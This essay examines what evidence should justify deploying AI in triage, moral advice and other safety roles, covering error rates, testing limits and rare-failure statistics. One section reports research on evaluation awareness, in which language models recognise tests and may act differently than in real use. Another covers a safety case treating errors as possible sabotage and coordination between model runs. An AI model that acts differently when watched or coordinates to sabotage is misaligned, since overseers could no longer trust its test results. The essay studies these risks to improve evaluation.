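# Evidence and the burden of proof for deploying AI in ethical and safety roles

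## The decision to deploy and the terms used to discuss it

Deploying an AI system means using it on real cases, outside its developer's tests. The developer has to approve this step first, then usually a buyer such as a hospital, and in some fields a regulator too. They all need some idea of how often the system will go wrong and how badly, but none of them can know for certain in advance. This uncertainty hardly matters for a program that recommends films, but it matters a good deal for a system with a safety or ethical role. A system has a safety role if its errors can injure or kill people, and an ethical role if its outputs help decide who gets what or what someone ought to do.

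Driving is the most obvious safety role. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency when a hospital cannot see everyone at once, is both a safety role and an ethical one, since moving one patient up the queue moves another down. Organ allocation is also both. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* how computer systems in the United States already help match donated kidneys to patients, under policies meant to get the most benefit from each transplant while reducing racial and economic disparities. Moral advice is the newest of these roles. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that people increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as moral advisers. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that in recent studies many ordinary people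 preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column.

### Advising and deciding

When an AI system advises, a person chooses what to do with its output, whereas a system that decides starts an action by itself. Hospitals now use both kinds. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advised triage nurses and helped them identify patients who needed critical care more accurately. Nahass and colleagues studied a system that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team when it detected that an inpatient was getting worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) reports more call-outs and fewer inpatient deaths in that study.

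An AI system deployed to give advice can end up making the decision in practice. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose functions include suggesting how urgently a person should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, point out that the output reaches the patient without going through a clinician, and that such services function as triage regardless of their disclaimers. People may also want to hand over the decision. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, one liked the idea of following the computer's decision and not having to feel guilty, though 17 of the 20 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. The claim that a system only advises is therefore partly a claim about how people behave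 around it, and it needs evidence like any other safety claim.

### Error rates and operating conditions

Developers and reviewers most readily quote the average error rate, which is the share of cases a system gets wrong, with every error counted equally. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short patient descriptions they had written. They presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each description. Half of the descriptions had a single right answer, which gave 480 responses to mark. The paper's percentages work out to 162 wrong responses, an average error rate of about 34%.

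In 83 of those 162 errors, the system told people who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor (over-triage). In another 33, it told people who needed an emergency department at once to get seen within 24 to 48 hours (under-triage). The average error rate would still be 34% if the two numbers were swapped, but many more people would be in danger. The 33 dangerous answers make up 52% of the responses on emergencies, the figure that drew attention, but they come from only four descriptions, 28 of them from a single asthma scenario. On a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the system under-triaged nobody.

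An error rate also depends on the conditions under which it was measured. A system's operating conditions are the cases, users and surroundings it meets in use, rather than in tests. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran something like an exam, in which the system had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions, and that nobody talks to a chatbot this way. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available where they worked. On their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose.

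This apparent vindication of the chatbots did not hold up when the same team went back to the original 60 descriptions. Rewriting those cases as patients might put them and allowing free answers slightly lowered accuracy, from 81.8% to 78.7%. On the four emergency descriptions, under-triage rose from 17% to 50%, although every free-text answer marked as a failure advised care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real use to go worse than their test, because real patients leave symptoms out and misapply good advice. Neither group watched real patients use the service, so the error rate in real use is still unknown, and the groups disagree about whether the test figure is too high or too low.

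Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that anyone who relies on tests has to assume that the test inputs resemble those in use. Operating conditions also change. For example, human drivers might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would make earlier safety records a poor guide.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

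Since the evidence is never complete, the decision to deploy depends a good deal on the rules for handling what is missing. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the question counts as settled. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts normally require only that a claim be more probable than not.

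Lawyers further divide the burden into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, explain the difference with a murder trial in which the accused pleads self-defence. The prosecution must produce evidence that he killed and that he meant to, but it does not have to rebut every possible defence in advance. The duty to produce evidence of self-defence therefore falls on the accused, who needs only a little for the court to consider the point. Once he has produced it, the prosecution has the duty to persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence, and if reasonable doubt remains, he goes free.

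The two duties can fall on different parties for AI systems as well. Suppose an outside researcher finds several cases in which a triage system told emergency patients to wait. Under one possible rule, this is enough to reopen the matter, and the developer must now persuade the regulator that the system is safe. Under another, the researcher must also persuade the regulator that the system is dangerous, and people keep using it in the meantime. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the system comes off the market under the first rule and stays on it under the second.

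ChatGPT Health was closer to the second pattern. OpenAI had its own health benchmark, which included emergency triage, and launched the service on 7 January 2026. The independent test appeared on 23 February, when the service had already reached millions of users. Ramaswamy and colleagues want the safety of such tools in emergencies demonstrated to outsiders before wide release. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives that name to a broader demand, that developers of high-risk AI show that their activities keep risk below limits set by a regulator. They would show this with a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting.

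The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so how sure one needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be (quoted in a Prindle Institute article on algorithms). Philosophers of science discuss this as inductive risk. *A New Kind of Risk?* (Silk 2024) applies the idea to AI developers. It argues that most of us would want more evidence before relying on a chemical hazard test that was right only 80% of the time, and that a developer whose system can do comparable harm should be as careful. On this view, no single standard of proof fits all AI systems. The same test results might be enough to justify deploying a film recommender but far too little for a triage adviser.

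### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Decision-makers can err by deploying a harmful system or by withholding a useful one. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easy to miss early, offers a possible example of each. Libnanews' *At the hospital, an AI alert is not enough to detect sepsis* compares two American studies. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked a detection tool against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. At the alarm threshold they used, it would have missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. The 2022 study followed a different tool in five hospitals. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, than patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

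The second result is an association, and quick confirmation might be more common on well-staffed wards. But if even part of the difference is due to the tool, a hospital that turned it down, perhaps after reading about the first tool, lost patients it could have saved. These losses are hard to see because nobody can identify which patients an alert would have saved.

Refusing to deploy a system also leaves current practice in place, and current practice has its own errors. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. Nurses there sorted patients on the five-level scale that most American emergency departments use. Judged by the treatment patients turned out to need, the nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, underestimating urgency in 3.3% and overestimating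 it in 28.9%.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and projected that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. They call this projection exploratory. The range depends on assumed alarm thresholds, and they conclude that the models still need trials in several hospitals before routine use. If the projection is roughly right, a department that waits for those trials will miss illnesses that AI could have helped it catch, while one that deploys now takes on the extra false alarms and any problems the existing studies did not find. The central question in allocating the burden of proof is how to weigh the harms of waiting against the harms of deploying early.

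In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter (2022) wrote that in one sense nothing could ethically justify the risk of a terrible error by an AI system. He added that people will use AI anyway, so the practical task is to limit the error through algorithm design, the choice of data, restrictions or bans in sensitive uses, and genuine and documented efforts to avoid tragedies.

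### A triage adviser with 50 errors in 10,000 cases

A hypothetical case helps show which questions an average leaves unanswered. A developer tests a triage adviser, a program that tells members of the public how soon they need medical care, on 10,000 cases. The program gets 50 of them wrong, but all the errors are minor and none would have killed anyone. The developer expects people to use it 10 million times a year.

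The average error rate is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%. That is far below the 32.2% that Sax and colleagues found among nurses, though the two figures come from different cases and define errors differently. If the rate holds in use, the adviser will make 10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 errors a year, or about 137 a day. Silk similarly says that a false-positive rate of 1 to 2% in programs that claim to detect AI-written essays may sound low but can still mean false accusations against millions of students.

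Fifty thousand errors do not by themselves show that the adviser is a bad idea. If every error only leads to an unnecessary appointment, and the people concerned would otherwise have guessed, the public may be much better off with the adviser. But the test result does not show that all the errors will be this mild. A fatal error that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in 10,000 test cases, but it would happen about 100 times a year.

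It also matters whom the errors affect. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a benchmark of chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 of the 150 cases (4.7%), including 4 of the 50 high-risk cases (8%). These numbers are small, but they show how an error rate can be low overall and higher for the patients who most need a right answer.

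The source of the 10,000 cases also matters. If clinicians wrote them, they may be very different from what a frightened person would type. A phrase that reliably causes the adviser to make mistakes will do so for everyone who uses it, whereas a nurse's bad habit affects only that nurse's patients. Someone also has to find out whether people check the advice with a clinician or just follow it.

Gaps like these are why many writers on AI safety hold that a low average error rate is not enough evidence for giving an AI system an ethical or safety role. Someone who accepts this view denies only that the 0.5% error rate is enough to justify deploying the triage adviser. They can still believe that the adviser is safe, or even that the developer should release it tomorrow.

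Those who hold this view have proposed three other kinds of evidence. Worst-case evaluation searches for the most harmful behaviour a system can show within stated limits, rather than its typical behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to rely on mathematical guarantees for much of it. In third-party adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people who neither built the system nor answer to its developer try to make it fail. Reasoning correspondence is the degree to which a model weighs the same considerations in the same way as people do when reaching a decision. Keswani and colleagues argue that on moral questions this can be more important than reaching the same verdict.

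## Average accuracy on test cases

The triage adviser's 0.5% error rate came from a held-out test. In this kind of test, the developer collects cases with known right answers, sets some aside, and trains the model on the rest. The developer then runs the model on the cases it has never seen and divides the number of errors by the number of cases. The separation is important because a model can memorise its training data. A model that had memorised 10,000 answers would score 100% on those cases and might still be useless for the next patient.

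Researchers do not always keep test data separate from model development. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a review of the field up to January 2023, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) describe how test data gradually leaks into development when researchers choose methods that did well on a benchmark, a standard shared test, and then report results on the same benchmark. They also cite a survey in which only 12.5% of studies of medical diagnostic and prognostic models included a test set.

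A properly run held-out test supports only the narrow conclusion that the model will get about the same share of new cases wrong if they come from the same source as the test cases. The triage adviser was tested on 10,000 cases, which makes the estimate fairly precise, and its true error rate is probably between 0.4% and 0.7%. Critics of average accuracy mostly accept this arithmetic, but they object that the figure leaves out things a hospital needs to know and that new cases rarely come from the same source.

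### Errors of unequal cost

Suppose a hospital can buy either of two triage advisers, tested on the same 10,000 cases. System A makes 50 errors, each causing 1 unit of harm, such as an unnecessary appointment. System B makes 20 errors. Nineteen of them also cause 1 unit each, but the other causes 1,000 because the patient dies.

The expected loss per case is the total cost of the errors divided by the number of cases:

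- System A: (50 × 1) ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 units
- System B: (19 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.1019 units

B's error rate is 0.2% and A's is 0.5%, so a hospital that looked only at error rates would buy B, even though B's expected loss is about 20 times as high. B's being worse does not depend much on the figure of 1,000. B is worse if its one grave error counts for more than 31 units, since 19 + 31 = 50, and most people would say that a death is worse than 31 unnecessary appointments.

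One proposed remedy, which Tshilidzi Marwala argues for in United Nations University's *Risks of AI Prediction Performance Should Be Measured* (2024), is for the system to report its confidence in each answer. He imagines a hospital with no doctor in sight, where a nurse relies on an AI system to read an X-ray. The system finds no pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). If it also reports being only 80% confident, the nurse has good reason to find a doctor, because a one-in-five chance of missing a clot is too high, even though "no embolism" is still the more likely answer.

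This only works if the confidence figures are about right. Leech and colleagues report that modern models are consistently overconfident, even on inputs from the same source as their training data. The nurse might see 99% confidence when 80% would have been accurate, and send the patient home.

### Groups of patients and copies of a model

An average also doesn't show who the errors affect. The triage adviser's 50 errors could be spread evenly, or 40 of them could fall on 500 patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. The overall error rate would be 0.5% either way, but in the second case those 500 patients would face a rate of 8%, and the other 9,500 a rate of about 0.1%. Leech and colleagues mention a real example, in which commercial object-recognition systems identified objects in wealthy households better than in poor ones.

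Developers should answer this objection by publishing a separate error rate for each group, but someone has to think of the right groups first. Most of ChatGPT Health's dangerous errors came from the one asthma scenario, and a breakdown by race or sex would not have revealed this. Small groups also contain few test cases, so their error rates are much less certain than the overall rate.

Another difficulty is that hospitals using the same model share its flaws. Imagine 100 hospitals, each with its own triage method, and suppose that each method has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw that kills ten patients a year. The expected toll is 100 × 0.01 × 10 = 10 deaths a year. Now suppose that all 100 hospitals use one model, which has a 1% chance of a flaw that kills ten patients a year at each hospital. The expected toll is still 10 deaths a year, but there is now a 99% chance of no deaths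 and a 1% chance of 1,000.

The shared model is not obviously worse. Once somebody finds the flaw, the developer can correct it everywhere, whereas retraining the staff of 100 hospitals is slow. But the flaw may be harder to find. When hospitals use separate methods, an affected hospital's death rate stands out against its neighbours'. When they all share a model, there is no unaffected hospital to compare them with, and a second opinion from another copy of the model will probably contain the same mistake. An average error rate cannot be used to tell these two situations apart, because it does not depend on whether errors happen together.

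### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even a complete account of a system's errors on a test only describes how it performs under the conditions of that test. Leech and colleagues point out that developers train systems on past data and people use them in the present, so there is always some mismatch. Performance falls as the mismatch grows. A buyer might still hope that the model with the better test score will also perform better when conditions change.

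D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020). They call a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. These models may have learned quite different things, but the test gives the developer no grounds for preferring one of them.

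For example, suppose that in the data used to develop the triage adviser, patients with dangerous chest pain nearly always use the word "severe". One version of the adviser learns to react to that word, and another learns to react to the combination of symptoms. Both do well on the held-out cases, where the word and the symptoms go together. They give different advice only when the symptoms appear without the word, as when a stoical patient writes that he has "a bit of tightness" in his chest and his left arm feels odd.

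D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same kind of model several times, with nothing changed but the random choices that every training run involves. The resulting models had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test. They then diverged on new conditions:

- When the researchers corrupted the images in an object-recognition task, some models coped noticeably better than others.
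- Models that screened photographs of the retina for disease performed differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.
- Models that classified skin conditions varied in how well they did on different skin types, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

This finding is harder to plan for than the familiar one that models get worse in new conditions. A developer could allow for a drop in accuracy if it were the same for every version, but here its size depends on which version the developer happened to train, and it can't be predicted from the held-out score. Two hospitals could buy products with the same architecture, training data and advertised accuracy, and get different results after a change of camera.

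The finding is also mildly encouraging because some of the versions coped. A developer who trains several versions and tests them on deliberately altered cases has a chance of picking a more robust one. Somebody has to guess which alterations will matter, though, and the need for this extra testing means the approach doesn't justify relying on average accuracy on ordinary held-out cases alone.

### Models that can recognise a test

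The inputs can differ between testing and use, as with cameras and skin types. A language model might also behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early example in which Claude 3 Opus, released by Anthropic in 2024, remarked unprompted during an information-retrieval exercise that it might be in a test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) and could often tell what they were for. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, larger ones were better at detecting tests. If that trend holds,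 the problem will get worse as models improve.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction that should separate "real use" from "test". They then checked whether this direction also distinguished ordinary user conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

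It did so in all six models, though only moderately well. At each network's best layer, the method ranked a random pair of prompts correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Heidari and colleagues had another model read 3,000 answers from each of the six, and it found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal also did not predict which answers would mention a test. However, when the researchers artificially pushed a model's activity towards the "test" side, most of the models they tried mentioned being tested more often, so the signal can affect what a model writes.

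Benchmark questions are written differently from ordinary conversation, and the internal signal may partly reflect that difference in style rather than any notion of being watched. Heidari and colleagues' comparison with random directions does not rule this out. The steering results concern what models write about tests and do not show that recognising a test raises a model's score.

The finding still undermines the easy check of searching test transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test", because a model could distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document describing how an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

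If a model behaves differently in use than in tests, more test cases would not help. A larger sample only gives the developer a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

### What the early moral benchmarks measured

Researchers have also used average accuracy to measure moral judgement. They collect short descriptions of conduct, ask people whether the conduct is acceptable, and count how often a model gives the same answer. ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, has about 130,000 examples. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives about 70 to 85% as the usual accuracy for models trained on part of such a dataset.

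Delphi seemed to do better still. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. On unseen examples from the same collection, it gave the expected answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. It also responded to small changes in a situation. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

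Jin and colleagues suspected that such scores depended on test cases resembling the training cases, and built MoralExceptQA to test this. It has 148 short scenarios about when someone may break a rule against jumping a queue, interfering with a neighbour's property, or "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. They invented the cannonballing rule for the study so that no model could have learned its exceptions from examples. Within each rule, they varied the reason for breaking it and who would gain or lose. For example, 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first in a deli queue, but only 5% would let someone skip an airport queue for a flight leaving in three hours.

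Most respondents favoured keeping the rule in 90 of the 148 scenarios, so a program that always answered "no, the rule stands" would be right 60.81% of the time. Delphi scored 61.26%, averaged over four wordings of the question, an advantage of less than one scenario. In almost 98% of its errors, Delphi refused an exception that people would allow. On the queue and property rules, its scores were identical to those of the program that always says no.

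Average accuracy also hid a difference that matters when choosing between two of the better methods. InstructGPT, an improved version of GPT-3, scored 64.36%. Jin and colleagues then had the same model first answer questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose, which raised the score only slightly, to 66.05%. However, about 98% of InstructGPT's original errors were refusals of a permissible exception, compared with 67% when the extra questions were added. The second version allowed more exceptions, including more that people would reject.

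An answer counts as right if it agrees with most of the American respondents, so disagreeing with a 70% majority counts the same as disagreeing with a 95% majority. A perfect score would be evidence of moral performance, but it wouldn't show whether the model reached its answers for the right reasons.

All these scores come from models from 2022 or earlier, and nobody should use them to judge current systems. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because Jin and colleagues put their scenarios online, where developers may have collected them as training data. Leech and colleagues note that developers of leading models usually keep their training data private, so outsiders struggle to distinguish reasoning from recall. The size of Delphi's drop in accuracy is still relevant. Its score fell from 92.8% to 61.26% when other researchers chose the cases, and a buyer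 who had seen only the first figure would have had no warning of the drop.

### Where an average is enough

A low average error rate may still be enough evidence to deploy a system if no single error can do much harm and someone corrects the system before errors pile up. Leech and colleagues observed that the AI products then earning money were mostly in fields where mistakes do little harm, such as copywriting and customer service.

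Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The sketch, from researchers mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe to use inside the company. The developer would train the assistant through debates between two AI systems, in which honest answers are supposed to win. If everything worked, the training would keep the share of wrong answers below some small limit, ε. Some answers could still be wrong, so the developer must also argue that the assistant cannot cause an unacceptable outcome while its error rate stays within that limit.

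To judge whether a use is low-stakes, Buhl and colleagues rely on a condition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2021. A use is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developer retrains it. If the worst decision loses 2 units and the developer retrains the system every 100 decisions, the loss between retrainings cannot exceed 200 units.

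In the sketch, the developer tries to meet this condition through how it uses the assistant. The assistant works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developer then resets everything. Buhl and colleagues also treat every error as a deliberate attempt at sabotage, and ask how many bad actions it would take to produce a convincing but false research paper. If a run involves 1,000 actions and ε is 1%, it will contain about 10 bad actions on average. Sabotage that needs 200 of them is then very unlikely, but sabotage that needs 5 is quite possible. The calculation also depends on the runs being isolated from each other, since errors could otherwise accumulate from one to the next. Buhl and colleagues list coordination between runs of the same underlying model as one way this isolation could fail.

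They acknowledge that the argument fails by definition in a high-stakes setting, and they expect the low-stakes condition not to hold for the most dangerous future systems. But they suggest that severe errors may be rarer than mild ones, because human judges are plausibly less likely to miss them. ChatGPT Health's results offer mixed support for this. It missed none of the textbook emergencies but often failed on the asthma case.

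A triage adviser for the general public does not meet the condition, since one wrong answer can kill someone and retraining the model later will not undo that. The same model might meet it if used to suggest leaflets for patients a nurse has already seen. So whether average accuracy is enough depends on the use as well as the model.

For high-stakes uses, a defender of averages can propose weighting each error by its severity. This is an improvement, and in the comparison of Systems A and B it would lead the hospital to buy A. Someone has to make the ethical judgement of how many unnecessary appointments are as bad as one death, but publishing the weights at least lets other people dispute it. Developers could also report the weighted figure separately for each group of patients.

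However, the weights apply only to errors that appear in the test, so they cannot correct for a new camera or for a model that behaves differently when tested. They also make the result depend heavily on a few cases. One patient accounts for 1,000 of System B's 1,019 units of harm. Without that patient in the sample, B would have had 19 units of harm to A's 50 and would have looked better on both measures. If B's fatal error occurs once in 10,000 uses, more than a third of tests of this size would miss it.

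## How much testing rare failures require

A system that makes no fatal errors in testing may still make them in use. Suppose the triage adviser has a fixed probability p of making a fatal error in any one case. The probability that it makes none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. After a test with no fatal errors, statisticians conventionally treat any value of p that makes this probability less than 5% as ruled out.

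The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

The triage adviser made no fatal errors in 10,000 cases, so the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. With 10 million uses a year, this result is compatible with up to about 3,000 fatal errors a year, though the true number could be zero. To show that there will be no more than 100 a year, the developer needs 300,000 cases without a fatal error. To show that there will be no more than one, it needs 30 million, which is three years' worth of use.

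### Miles without a death

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

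That figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, some people probably will die, and the company then has to estimate the death rate. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
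|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements take more miles to demonstrate. If the cars had 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, the last row's 11 billion miles would become 215 billion, which would take the same fleet nearly 10,000 years. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

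The number of miles required also depends heavily on the standard of proof. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. Kalra and Paddock also mention that regulators could ask only for evidence that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers, which might take fewer miles.

A fleet of 2,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in less than eight months, but a company with that many cars on public roads has arguably already deployed them. Evidence about deaths therefore comes mostly from the driving records of cars in service.

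### One failure in a billion hours

Long before driverless cars, designers of critical aircraft systems were aiming for failure rates of around one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes 3 ÷ 0.000000001 = 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running side by side.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), used a stricter target as their example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single system that met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. They then examined some apparent shortcuts.

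One approach is to find and fix bugs, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment, fixing bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the rate the ten-hour target requires. Testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug alone to appear.

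Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, they fail together once in 100 million. But programmers may all get the same hard case wrong, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to using one language model to check another, especially if the two were trained on much the same text.

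They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time in their example drops to 16 days. A triage adviser looks like a good candidate for this exception because a developer can run millions of written cases in parallel.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. If a physician spent one minute on each of 30 million answers, the marking would take 500,000 hours. The developer could have another program mark the answers, but if that program fails to detect a certain kind of fatal error, it will pass every answer containing it.

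Software engineers broadly agree about these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

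Ashmore (2014) partly disagrees in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But he doubts that quantifying reliability will be practical in every case.

### What prior knowledge adds

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian calculation also uses what the assessor believed before the test. The assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, then revises those probabilities using the results.

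This makes little difference for an assessor with no prior knowledge of the failure rate. If the assessor initially treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the upper bound after n clean cases is still about 3/n. The chance that the next n cases will also be clean is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), or about one half. After its clean test, the triage adviser would therefore have only about an even chance of handling another 10,000 cases, or about nine hours of public use, without a fatal error.

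Suppose instead that the assessor has good engineering reasons to be 90% sure that the fatal error rate is one in 10 million. The other 10% goes to a rate of one in 100,000. A run of 10,000 clean cases has a probability of 0.999 at the lower rate and 0.905 at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate after the test is:

(0.1 × 0.905) ÷ (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 0.999) = 0.091

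The test moved the assessor from 10% to 9.1%, so nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test. A clean run of 300,000 cases, a hundredth of the 30 million required without prior knowledge, would bring the figure down to about 0.6%. But a colleague who started at 50% would still be at 5% after the same 300,000 cases, and both have assumed that rates in between, such as one in a million, are impossible.

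Prior knowledge can therefore save a great deal of testing, but someone has to justify it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, which limits what they can support. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis behind a one-in-a-billion claim is wrong and the real rate is one in 100,000, the expected rate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the claimed figure.

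Developers of large AI models also have less evidence to draw on than aircraft engineers, who can inspect a program's code and point to decades of similar systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that moving from everyday reliability to that of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

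### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Testers can recover some of this information with language models, because the models usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The same message from a patient might usually get safe advice but, very occasionally, dangerous advice.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works as follows:

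1. The developer takes a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will meet in use.
2. It measures the elicitation probability p of each query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. It converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores.
4. It plots these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are (top 1 in 1,000, top 2 in 1,000 and so on) and fits a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect one.
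5. It extends the line to the worst query in 100,000 or in a million, and converts the score back into a probability.

Suppose that the tenth-worst of 1,000 queries produces dangerous advice once in 10,000 (10^4) attempts, and the worst once in 1,000 (10^3). A tenfold increase in rarity has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, which multiplies it by three-quarters. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by three-quarters again. The exponent falls to 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and to about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, which would therefore produce dangerous advice about 2% of the time. A test that ran each of the original 1,000 queries once would very probably have found no dangerous advice.

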